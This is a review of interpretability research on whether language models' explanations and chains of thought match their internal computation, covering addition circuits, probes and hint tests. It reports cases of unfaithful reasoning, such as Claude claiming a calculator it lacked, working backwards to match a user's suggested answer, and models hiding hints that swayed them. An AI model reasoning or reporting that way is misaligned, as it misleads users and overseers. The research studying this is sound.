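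Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested whether Olmo-3-7B, an open model, uses the carries that probes can read while it writes out its working. The test used 64 pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column. Swapping the carry should have changed only that column's digit in the answer.

A method that learned which part of the activations to swap produced the predicted answer for 12.5% of pairs in the finished model and 1.6% in an earlier checkpoint. Copying the activations directly never produced the predicted answer. So a model can contain information about carries without obviously using it to calculate. However, these models had written down earlier steps and may have taken the carry from their own text, so the result may not apply when a model answers without writing out steps.

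A description of a model's algorithm can hardly be wrong if it leaves out enough detail. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the middle layers, the claim that the model first adds two particular numbers and then the third was only partly accurate, whichever two numbers they chose. The claim that the model represents the total of all three was perfectly accurate in every layer, but only because it leaves out how the model reaches that total.

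"I carried the 1" can also be read in two ways. It could mean only that the tens digit comes out right when the ones add up to more than nine, but that is true of every correct method of addition, so it doesn't tell us which one Claude used. It could also mean that the model computed a carry and used it, and the circuit is evidence against that. The first, coarse reading is hard to defend because Claude's explanation includes "3+5+1=9", which names particular intermediate values.

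### What if the model uses several methods at once?

Haiku estimates the size of a sum and works out its last digit in parallel, whereas children usually use one strategy at a time. So "which strategy did you use?" may not have a single answer for Haiku.

Researchers can avoid this problem by checking individual claims instead of asking for one label. If Claude had said it knew that 6+9 ends in 5, it would have described one of the two paths correctly and left out the other. If it had said it guessed about 92, it would have described part of the other path. Claude gave neither description in full, and neither path involves carrying. The objection therefore doesn't make this explanation accurate, but it does affect how researchers should score explanations in general.

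Researchers could compare a model's report with the circuit using two scores, which correspond to Russo and colleagues' distinction between commission and omission. The first is the share of reported steps that appear in the circuit. The second is the share of the circuit's main paths that the report mentions. Claude reported three steps (adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens), but only the first appears in the circuit. It mentioned one of the two main paths. Researchers would have to decide how to divide up the steps before reading the explanations, because the scores depend on that choice.

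Averaging across problems can also make a model seem to mix methods on every problem when it uses different methods for different problems. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the middle layers of their model represent different quantities for different sums. At a given layer, the model might already have added the first two numbers for some sums but not for others. They got a more accurate account by assigning each sum to the description that fitted it best and leaving some sums without one. Where such an assignment works, it makes sense to ask about each sum separately.

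### Why one example cannot measure accuracy

The exchange about 36+59 shows that a model's explanation can be wrong, but it is only weak evidence about how often that happens. Even if Claude's explanations were right for 90% of sums, one sum in ten would still produce a mismatch like this one. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, not as a representative sample.

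Collecting more examples would help, but it would not be enough to count how often the explanation and the circuit agree. Suppose a model adds by columns on 60 of 100 problems and uses another method on the other 40, but always says that it added by columns:

| | Circuit: columns | Circuit: other method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report: columns | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Report: other method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
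| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The reports are right 60% of the time, yet they tell us nothing about which method the model used on a given problem. *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement that psychologists often use to compare two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the reports would match the circuits by chance, given the totals for each. Here it is 1.00 × 0.60 + 0 × 0.40 = 0.60. Observed agreement is also 0.60, so kappa is 0.

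Now suppose the model's reports vary:

| | Circuit: columns | Circuit: other method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report: columns | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Report: other method | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The reports match the circuits on 90 of the 100 problems. The agreement expected by chance is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.52, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

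If a model used the same method for every sum and always reported it correctly, the expected agreement would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. Researchers couldn't then tell an accurate report from a stock phrase that happened to be true, so they need problems that the model solves in different ways. That could be difficult with Haiku, whose addition circuit has the same overall structure across two-digit sums.

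### Reports collected over many problems

No published study of current or older models seems to have asked a model how it solved each of many sums and compared each reply with the circuit that produced that answer. Several studies come close in some respects.

*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a self-published study, tested two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 30 problems that asked for an estimate, such as the population of Senegal, and included a misleading figure. When the models were asked what could bias the estimate and answered before estimating, they named the misleading figure every time. But the figure clearly shifted the typical estimate in only 8 of the 60 combinations of problem and model. Because the reports never varied, kappa is 0, as it is for the model that always reports columns.

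When asked what had changed the estimate, the models named the figure in only 5% to 9% of trials. These reports were still somewhat informative, because the models named the figure in 42% of the 24 trials where the estimate had moved clearly towards it, compared with 4.5% of the other 336.

Those numbers imply that the reports were right in about 92% of trials, slightly less than the 93% a model would have scored by never mentioning the figure. Kappa for the actual reports is about 0.36. Even that may overstate the models' ability to report on their own computation. In most of the combinations with a clear shift, they had repeated the misleading figure as their estimate, so anyone could have noticed the influence by comparing the two numbers.

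The large effect of wording is similar to Kirk and Ashcraft's results with adults, and it matters for the exchange about 36+59. "How did you get that?" can be a question about what the model did or a request to show that 95 is right. Claude's reply is a good answer to the request. Nobody seems to have tested whether a more precise question about the sum would get a more accurate reply.

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) examined models' activations, but it used factual questions. To name the home country of the director of *Persona*, for example, a model can first identify the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then his country, Sweden. The researchers asked models to explain their answers and noted the intermediate step in each explanation. They then checked whether they could read that step from the model's activations while it answered.

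For correct answers, the researchers found the named step in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. These figures don't measure how often the explanations were accurate, because finding "Ingmar Bergman" in the activations doesn't show that the model used it to reach "Sweden". The researchers also didn't compare the match rate with chance. A model that can name the director of *Persona* could do so in any explanation, whether or not it retrieved his name before answering.

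*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) shows how a model might give nearly the same report every time. The study measured the probability that two Qwen models assigned to short descriptions of three methods: multiplying by columns, splitting a number into parts, and rounding and then adjusting. Some of the problems suited one method in particular. For example, 49×51 is easy by rounding because it equals 50² − 1, while 47×60 suits splitting.

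Overall, both models favoured the description of splitting, whether the problem appeared as text or as an image, although the strength of the preference varied with the numbers in the problem. Balter and colleagues take this as a sign of which method the models tend to follow. But they didn't compare the preference with a circuit, so it might only show which description is most natural in that context. If a model described splitting for almost every product, its reports would be right about as often as it actually split.

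Some research doesn't compare the model's account with its circuit. *Explaining arithmetic failure in LLMs* (2026) describes an interview in which a state-of-the-art model said it fails at calculation because it doesn't really calculate but generates plausible patterns of language. The preprint treats this explanation as support for the view that language models' architecture was never designed for calculation.

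Believing a model that says it is a mere text predictor is the same mistake as believing that Claude carried the one because it said so. People have written a great deal about both ideas, so a model could give either explanation by repeating what it had read. Experiments on other models, such as the swap of lookup features in Haiku, also contradict the general claim that language models are mere text predictors.

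## Are steps written before the answer more accurate than explanations given afterwards?

Steps written before an answer can affect it, but Claude explained how it added 36 and 59 only after answering 95, so the explanation could not have helped produce that answer. If Claude had first written "6+9=15, carry the 1", writing that step might have caused it to carry the one.

In this respect, a model that writes steps is more like a child adding on paper than a person thinking aloud. The child writes a small 1 above the tens column to record the carry, then reads it when adding the tens. If someone changed the 1 to a 2, the child's answer would probably be ten too high.

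Researchers can make the same kind of change to a model's written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced intermediate results in chains of thought on two tasks, and the final answers often changed as expected.

However, a model's steps could be for show, like the working a child writes out only because the teacher wants to see it, when the child already knows the answer. AI researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which is close to what "veridical" means for a report. (The faithfulness score for circuits measures something else.) *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separates tests of individual steps from tests of the whole chain, which check whether the answer depends on the text or whether the text omits an important influence.

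### Three chains of thought and their circuits

Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuits behind three chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first required the square root of 0.64, and the circuit computed the square root of 64, as the written step implied.

In the second example, Claude needed cos(23423), which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The circuit diagram showed no calculation, and the researchers think Claude was guessing, though they can't rule out a computation that their method missed. For example, the cosine of a random large number is most likely to be close to 1 or −1, and Claude could have used that fact to choose likely digits.

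In the third case, Claude needed to multiply the same cosine by 5, but this time the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, a value it had found by working backwards from the user's answer. The circuit that produced the 8 started from the user's 4 and the 5 that Claude was about to multiply by, and led to a feature for 4/5 = 0.8.

With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 is correct to one decimal place. Someone who checked the step with a calculator could easily have concluded that Claude had calculated it.

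The researchers tested this explanation in two ways. First, they suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, and in each case Claude's response moved away from 0.8. Second, they changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, Claude's chain of thought consistently ended at the suggested answer. In the square-root problem, Claude always found that the square root of 64 was 8, sometimes after second-guessing itself. The second test doesn't require access to a model's activations, so researchers can also use it on models whose circuits they can't trace.

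Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, so the cases don't show how well the method would detect an invented step that nobody suspected. The diagrams also don't show why Claude took the user's answer into account.

A circuit diagram also explains only one token. The diagram for the 8 in 0.8 shows how Claude got that number, but not whether Claude then multiplied it by 5 or repeated the user's 4. A model can therefore use a written step even if it didn't get that step the way the text implies.

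### When does the answer become available?

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied many chains of thought instead of a few selected ones. They gave models single-digit arithmetic problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", along with three worked examples showing how to write out the solution. For this problem, the chain first repeats both equations and gives the result "B=5". It then returns to the equation for A, substitutes 5 for B to get "A=1+5", and ends with "A=6".

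If a model works out A while reading the problem, the chain of thought is unnecessary. To find out when each value became available, the researchers trained a separate probe for every variable, layer and token position. They trained the probes on 10,000 problems and tested them on 2,000 that shared no expressions, such as 2+3, with the training set. They counted a value as available once a probe could read it with more than 90% accuracy.

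The table shows the best accuracy of any probe for Qwen2.5-7B, before and during the chain:

| Problem | Variable | Calculations needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A=1+B, B=2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A=1+B, B=2 | A | 1 | 36% | 100% |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2 | C | 1 | 51% | 100% |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2 | B | 2 | 23% | 100% |
| A=1+B, B=2+C, C=1+2 | A | 3 | 18% | 100% |
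| A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5 | C (not needed) | 1 | 44% | 24% |

The probes could read a value early only if the problem stated it. They could read calculated values reliably only during the chain, usually a few tokens before the model wrote them, and they never became reliable for unneeded values. The researchers found the same pattern for needed values in nine models from the Qwen, Yi, Llama and Mistral families, with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

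Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test which parts of the text the answer depended on. They copied activations from a different problem into one equation at a time, four layers at once, while keeping the written text fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying into the later part of the chain often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, but copying into the original question had little effect. When the model wrote the 5 in "A=1+5", it depended on "B=5" and not on the earlier "B=2+3", so it apparently reused its written result instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

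Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought is faithful because the models compute their answers while writing it. That conclusion is reasonable for these problems, but two of their results are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

The first is that the original question has little effect. The chain repeats every equation, so the model no longer needs the question once the chain is written. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B by replacing the activations at the end of B's equation in the question. In a small check of 40 pairs of problems with the full chain, this never changed the value that the model wrote for B. It changed B in 96% of pairs when a shorter chain went straight to "B=5, A=6".

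Second, the probes' low accuracy before the chain of thought does not show that the value was absent. Merin compared prompts that differed in a single digit and found that information about the digit was still present at the end of the prompt. Yet an ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, read the digit correctly in only 12% to 27% of cases.

A probe can also find information in a place where the model doesn't use it. When Qwen2.5-7B completed "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", a simple classifier could read the country at the last token with at least 92% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. But in the layers Merin tested, replacing the activations there with those from a prompt about another country did not change the answer. The model had used the country earlier, at the name of the city.

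Merin also ran a stronger test of whether Qwen works out B in advance, using problems that the model answered without a chain. Merin replaced all the activity at the five positions between B's equation and the answer. If the model had been passing B along through those positions, the answer should have changed in a predictable way. The predicted change occurred in at most 0.3% of pairs, compared with about 90% when Merin replaced the activity at one of the digits in the problem. This supports Kudo and colleagues' view that the model doesn't calculate B early and keep it for later. In another version of the test, 8% of answers changed, so a weak early trace of the final answer remains possible. For problems that the model solved with a chain, Merin's methods could not determine whether it works out B in advance.

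### Answers that are ready before the text reveals them

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that, on easier questions, a model's answer was often available long before its chain of thought revealed it. The study used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

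The researchers used three methods to predict a model's final answer from an unfinished chain:

- A probe read the model's activations up to that point.
- A prompt interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
- Another language model read only the text and judged which answer it indicated, if any.

If the first two methods succeed well before the third, the text lags behind the model's activations. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. Goodfire's shorter account of the work, *Reasoning Theater*, says the term does not imply deception.

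On MMLU-Redux, the best probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's or GPT-OSS's final choice with 88% accuracy, averaged across all positions in the chain of thought, compared with 25% for guessing. When one question asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the chain began. The model still wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all the options three times.

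To compare the two sets of questions, the researchers scored how differently the probe's and the text reader's accuracy changed over the chain. A score near 0 means they rose together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its chains were partly performative even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 needed more of their chains of thought to answer the same MMLU-Redux questions.

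Even when the answer can be predicted early, the model may still be reasoning afterwards, just as a person may suspect from the start that B is right and still check the other options carefully. Interrupting the model is a stronger test, because it shows what the model would have answered without the rest of the chain. On MMLU-Redux, ending DeepSeek-R1's chains as soon as the probe was 95% confident removed 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy, so the removed text had little effect on how often the model was right.

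*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides evidence that an answer formed before the written steps can influence the final one. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that predicted its answer before it wrote any steps. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

Some parts of a chain may be more informative than others. Boppana and colleagues looked for places where DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or wrote that it had realised something. These were about half as common in chains where the probe was confident throughout as in other chains, which suggests that they partly reflect real uncertainty. However, they did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) tested individual steps in mathematical reasoning and found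 that only a small subset influenced the answer, often mixed in with steps that did not.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kudo and colleagues' problems require several calculations, each using the result of the one before, while many MMLU-Redux questions require only a remembered fact. The studies' findings are therefore compatible if models rely on written steps mainly when they can't easily reach the answer without them. DeepSeek-R1's results on GPQA-Diamond fit this explanation, and Kudo and colleagues warn that simpler tasks may give different results.

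The explanation is plausible but not fully tested, because the studies also differed in their models, probes and kinds of answer. Problems also don't divide sharply into easy and hard. Qwen2.5-7B solved 99.5% of Kudo and colleagues' two-step problems with a short chain and 77.8% without one. For many of those problems, the model may have used the chain to calculate the answer even though it could have solved them without it.

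A sum such as 36+59 is probably one of the easy questions, since Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer it immediately. If Claude wrote out the schoolbook method first, it could still compute the answer with its usual circuit, without using the written steps. Written steps may help more with longer sums, but the benefit can be modest. Dalton compared answers with and without written steps on sums of two, four and six digits. Writing out the steps improved the finished Olmo-3 model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on the problems where it completed both kinds of answer.

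### Do chains of thought mention what influenced them?

Many studies of chains of thought add a misleading hint to a question and check whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that such hints could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. That same year, Lanham and colleagues shortened chains or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

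*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

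These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second automatic classifier gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same cases. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure, which Young thinks is partly because the new hints were more explicit. As with children's reports of retrieval, differences within one study are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

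Young also compared the chains with the final text the models wrote for the user. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final texts. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 93% and 0%. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that in 55.4% of cases the models acknowledged the hint only in the chain.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that steps written before the answer are more accurate, because nobody had asked the models to explain themselves in the final text. The final text left out the hint, but a short reply leaves out many other things too. In Eftekharizadeh's study, the models did have to explain their choices, and they rarely mentioned the expert who had influenced them. However, that study used other models and a different hint, so comparing the two sets of figures isn't a fair test of whether timing affects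 accuracy.

A chain can omit a hint and still show how the model reached its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives the example of a model asked whether a coin can travel along a sea of mercury. The model first wrote that mercury's high viscosity would stop the coin, and answered no. After a hint that a professor favoured the other answer, it wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity and would carry the coin along. The hint may have changed the argument, and the argument may then have led to the answer. Some chains that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness. But such a chain still does not show why the model adopted one claim about mercury rather than the other, much as Claude's working did not show that its 0.8 came from the user's answer.

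Results from newer models are more encouraging, though they come from a different kind of test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answer to a similar question, such as a diagnosis for a patient of a different age. The explanations produced 11% to 37% of the largest possible improvement in the predictions. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all the other models predicted incorrectly.

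Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for the user, so both can contain information about a model's behaviour. But an account can help someone predict a model's answers and still misdescribe how the model computes them. For example, someone who believed that Claude adds by carrying would correctly predict its answers to most other sums, despite being wrong about its method.

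### What a written step can show

A step in the chain of thought may have no effect on the answer, even if it matches a concept in the model's activations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for internal concepts that a model used both in its chain of thought and when answering directly. They removed these shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The amount of overlap did not reliably predict the size of this drop, so they argue that tests of faithfulness need interventions.

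To test whether Olmo-3-7B relies on the carries it writes down, Dalton blocked attention to selected parts of the chain, so that later tokens could not draw on them directly. Hiding only the line that applied a carry, such as "2+4+1", changed the relevant digit only slightly more often than hiding a random line. Hiding both that line and the one that produced the carry had a clearly larger effect in the finished model than hiding two random lines. The model could apparently recover a carry from either line, but had more trouble when both were hidden.

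Hiding both lines also disturbed other digits, so the effect may not come only from the lost carry. This is still better evidence that the model uses written carries than anyone has found for carries inside Olmo-3. Dalton's attempts to change those internal carries mostly failed to produce the predicted answer.

None of this shows how the model carries out an individual step. When Qwen2.5-7B writes "A=1+5, A=6", the experiments show that it uses the 5 it wrote earlier. It does the addition in a forward pass, which the text doesn't record. Asking for smaller steps makes each calculation simpler, but the text still leaves out how the model does it.

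*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) examined the circuit that produced one such step. A model had to evaluate 7×((5+9)+7). After finding that 5+9 is 14, it wrote 7×14=98, multiplying before it had added the last 7. The text showed where the mistake was but not what had caused it. The circuit contained a multiplication feature that had become active too early. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model wrote 14+7=21 and then reached the correct answer, 147.

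The same division would apply if Claude wrote "6+9=15, carry the 1" before adding 36 and 59. If a researcher changed the written 1 to a 2 and Claude then answered 105 instead of 95, that would be good evidence that Claude had used the written carry. "I carried the 1" would then be a fair description of what it did in the original chain. The researcher would still have to look at the circuit to find out how Claude got 15 from 6 and 9.

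## What can stand in for solution times in a model?

Siegler could use solution times to test children's reports because a sum that needs more counting takes longer. Timing a model doesn't provide the same test, because a forward pass runs the same layers for every sum. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that when neuroscientists at MIT compared models with people, they decided against measuring the models' processing time because it depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes.

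A substitute for solution time must be independent of the model's report and must show different patterns for different methods. Several measures meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because most of these measures track how difficult a problem is, and the same sum can be difficult for several methods.

### The layer at which the answer appears

Every sum passes through every layer, but the answer may form at an earlier layer for some sums than for others. Researchers often look for the answer with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. Applied at each layer, it gives a probability for every possible next token.

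Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used the logit lens to compare models with people. Some of their questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield. At each layer, they measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer:

preference = log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

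One substitute is the *time to decision*, the layer from which the model consistently prefers the right answer. In 18 language models tested on tasks other than arithmetic, this layer generally came later when the wrong answer was tempting. In many cases, measures of this kind also improved predictions of people's performance on the same questions, including their response times, compared with using only the model's final probabilities. The approach assumes that an easy problem needs fewer layers.

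The evidence from arithmetic is mixed. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* applied the same technique to GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers. When all the numbers were below 100, the correct sum became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34. For sums with numbers up to 520, it emerged around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply in the last layer. But *Addition in Four Movements* found no clear link between a sum's difficulty and when the answer became available.

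That study also shows that the layer at which an answer appears depends on the method used to detect it. Probes could decode the sum by about layer 17 or 18, but the logit lens first ranked it top somewhere between layers 23 and 31. A late answer on the logit lens may therefore mean that the model had already computed the result and needed more layers to turn it into a token.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give a further reason for doubt. They expected models to use more layers on problems with more steps, since a later step needs the result of an earlier one. But they found that the average depth of the layers that mattered for later predictions did not depend on the difficulty of a mathematics problem or on the number of facts a question required. The second half of the network seemed mainly to refine the probabilities of the next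 token.

Even a reliable difference between layers would be hard to use as a test of carrying. A child who has nothing to carry saves time by skipping that step, but a model can't skip its layers, so a component that checks for a carry takes up the same layers whether or not it finds one. A model that carries could produce its answers to 36+59, which needs a carry, and 41+54, which doesn't, at the same depth.

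### How much the model writes

Reasoning models write before they answer, so researchers can count tokens instead of seconds. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) compares people and DeepSeek-R1 on the same problems, which were of seven kinds. The model generally wrote more on problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average correlation between human time and model tokens within one kind of problem as 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97, but this is based on only seven averages. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both people and the model, and puzzles with coloured grids were the most.

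Several psychologists objected. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that models write at length even about 2+2. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike but work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is real, but did not claim that it shows people and models use the same algorithm.

Hu and Wang's own experiment comes closer to testing method, because it compared sums that need a carry with sums that don't. When the problems were written in digits, people took longer on sums with a carry, and GPT-OSS-120B wrote more tokens for them. Neither difference was reliable when the problems were written in words. Hu and Wang take this shared pattern as evidence that chain length varies with the structure of a problem and isn't just a habit of wordiness.

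The evidence is suggestive, but finding a reliable difference in one format and not in the other doesn't show that the formats differ. Writing out "carry the 1" uses tokens, so the token count may only reflect a step that is already visible in the chain of thought.

Token counts are most convincing when researchers know how much work a problem requires. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch to find paths through mazes, using written traces of a standard search algorithm. They therefore knew how many operations the algorithm needed for each maze. On new mazes of the kind used in training, the model's traces tended to be longer when the algorithm's were longer. On some other kinds of maze, this relationship disappeared. On grids without walls, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and sometimes kept writing until it reached its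 limit of about 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how familiar a problem is, not how much computation it needs. But their model often failed outside its training data, so it may have stopped following the algorithm there. DeepSeek-R1 also learned differently, through rewards for correct answers. Still, the experiment shows that a good match between length and computation on familiar problems doesn't guarantee one on unfamiliar problems.

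Problem length can also produce a misleading match between models and people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and people's solution times, so it removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still matched people's times. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between reasoning models and people on tasks with made-up words.

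*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions led to longer chains, but that among several attempts at the same question, the shorter chains were better. Someone who compared only averages across different questions could wrongly conclude that writing more helps.

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on counting tokens by combining length with depth. For each token in a chain, they found the layer at which the model's prediction came close to its final one. They then measured the share of tokens that settled only in roughly the last 15% of layers. Connecting words such as "and" often settled early, while the tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. Across eight model variants and four sets of hard questions, this share had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared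 with −0.59 for the number of tokens. Each correlation used the averages of only five groups of answers, which tends to make a relationship look stronger. The measure also predicts whether a model succeeds, which doesn't show what method it used, because any sound method can succeed.

None of these counts would help with the answer Claude gave to 36+59, because it answered at once. There was no chain to measure.

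### How probable the right answer is

A model that answers immediately still gives a probability to every possible token. According to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), research on logical reasoning has found that the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices is larger on questions that people answer faster. This gap can therefore serve as a rough measure of difficulty, even when every answer is right.

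The probability a model assigns to its answer is a weak sign of the method it used. That probability can be low because the numbers in a sum are rare in the training data, because the model's method is imprecise, or because the prompt leaves open whether to write "95" or "The answer is 95".

The probabilities of particular wrong answers are more informative than the probability of the right one, because they indicate how the model would get a sum wrong rather than how hard the sum is. If two models both give 95 a probability of 98% for 36+59, but one puts most of the remaining 2% on 85 and the other divides it between 85 and 105, they are probably prone to different kinds of error.

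### Errors that a rule predicts

Baeumel and colleagues used errors in this way to test their one-digit lookahead rule, which gives only a guess when the next column doesn't determine the carry. This happens more often when a model has more numbers to add.

When a model adds k numbers, the largest carry that can enter a column is

c_max = ⌊9k / 10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the next column adds up to t, its carry must lie between ⌊t/10⌋ and ⌊(t + c_max)/10⌋. When these are equal, the rule is certain. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random.

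For 186+261+198+256, c_max is 3 and the tens add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2, from 28, or 3, from 31. The ones add up to 21, which brings the tens to 30, so the correct carry is 3. The rule therefore gets the first digit of 901 right half the time and otherwise gives an 8.

Of the 37 possible totals for a column of four digits, from 0 to 36, nine leave the carry open. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predicted an accuracy of (28 + 9 × 0.5)/37, or 87.8%, for the first digit. This calculation counts every total once, although some are much more common than others. Two random digits add up to 9 in ten of the hundred possible pairs, but to 18 in only one. Allowing for this lowers the predictions slightly:

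| Numbers added | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 55% |

The researchers gave Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models addition problems with two to eleven three-digit numbers, 5,000 problems for each length. As the problems got longer, accuracy on the first digit of the answer fell roughly as the rule predicted, but it dropped below the prediction for long sums, perhaps because they are rare in training data. With two numbers, Mistral got 94.0% of first digits right, Gemma 2 2B got 92.2%, and Gemma 2 9B got 98.8%, which is higher than the rule allows.

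A falling curve is modest evidence, since almost any method gets worse as sums get longer. A more specific test used five sets of 100 two-number sums, chosen so that the rule would succeed on three and have to guess on the other two. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right:

| Kind of sum | Example | Rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't make 9 | 231+124 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
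| Carry from the ones stops at the tens | 236+125 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the ones reaches the hundreds | 246+155 | 50% | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Carry from the tens | 252+163 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| No carry, tens make 9 | 256+142 | 50% | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors fall where the rule predicts. The last row is especially informative because 256+142 involves no carrying, so someone adding on paper from the ones column would have no reason to find it harder than 231+124. If Mistral reported that it had added the columns from right to left, its errors on such sums would be evidence against the report, without any need to examine its activations.

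But the models did better on the two difficult sets than the rule allows. A model with no information about the ones digits would average 50% across the two sets, however it guessed. Always carrying, for example, would give 100% on one set and 0% on the other. Mistral averaged 74%, Gemma 2 2B about 72% and Gemma 2 9B 87%. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 9B tends to carry when it is unsure, which would help explain its 94% on one set but not its high average. The rule is good at predicting which sums are difficult, but these models seem to have some information that it leaves out.

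### Two imaginary calculators

The same approach could test what Claude said about 36+59. Two idealised calculators can illustrate how, though neither is meant as a model of Claude. One adds by columns but sometimes fails to carry. The other always gets the last digit right, roughly estimates the total, and returns the number with that last digit nearest to its estimate.

| Sum | Calculator that forgets to carry | Calculator that estimates |
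|---|---|---|
| 36+59 = 95 | 85 | 95 if the estimate is 92, 85 if it is 88, 105 if it is 102 |
| 31+42 = 73 | 73, since there is nothing to forget | 73 if the estimate is 72, 63 if it is 66, 83 if it is 79 |

An answer of 85 to the first sum doesn't show which calculator produced it, even though it looks like a forgotten carry. Only the estimating calculator can answer 63 to the second sum, so that answer identifies it. An answer of 83 would be weaker evidence, because a real column adder might occasionally carry when it shouldn't, though that mistake couldn't produce 63.

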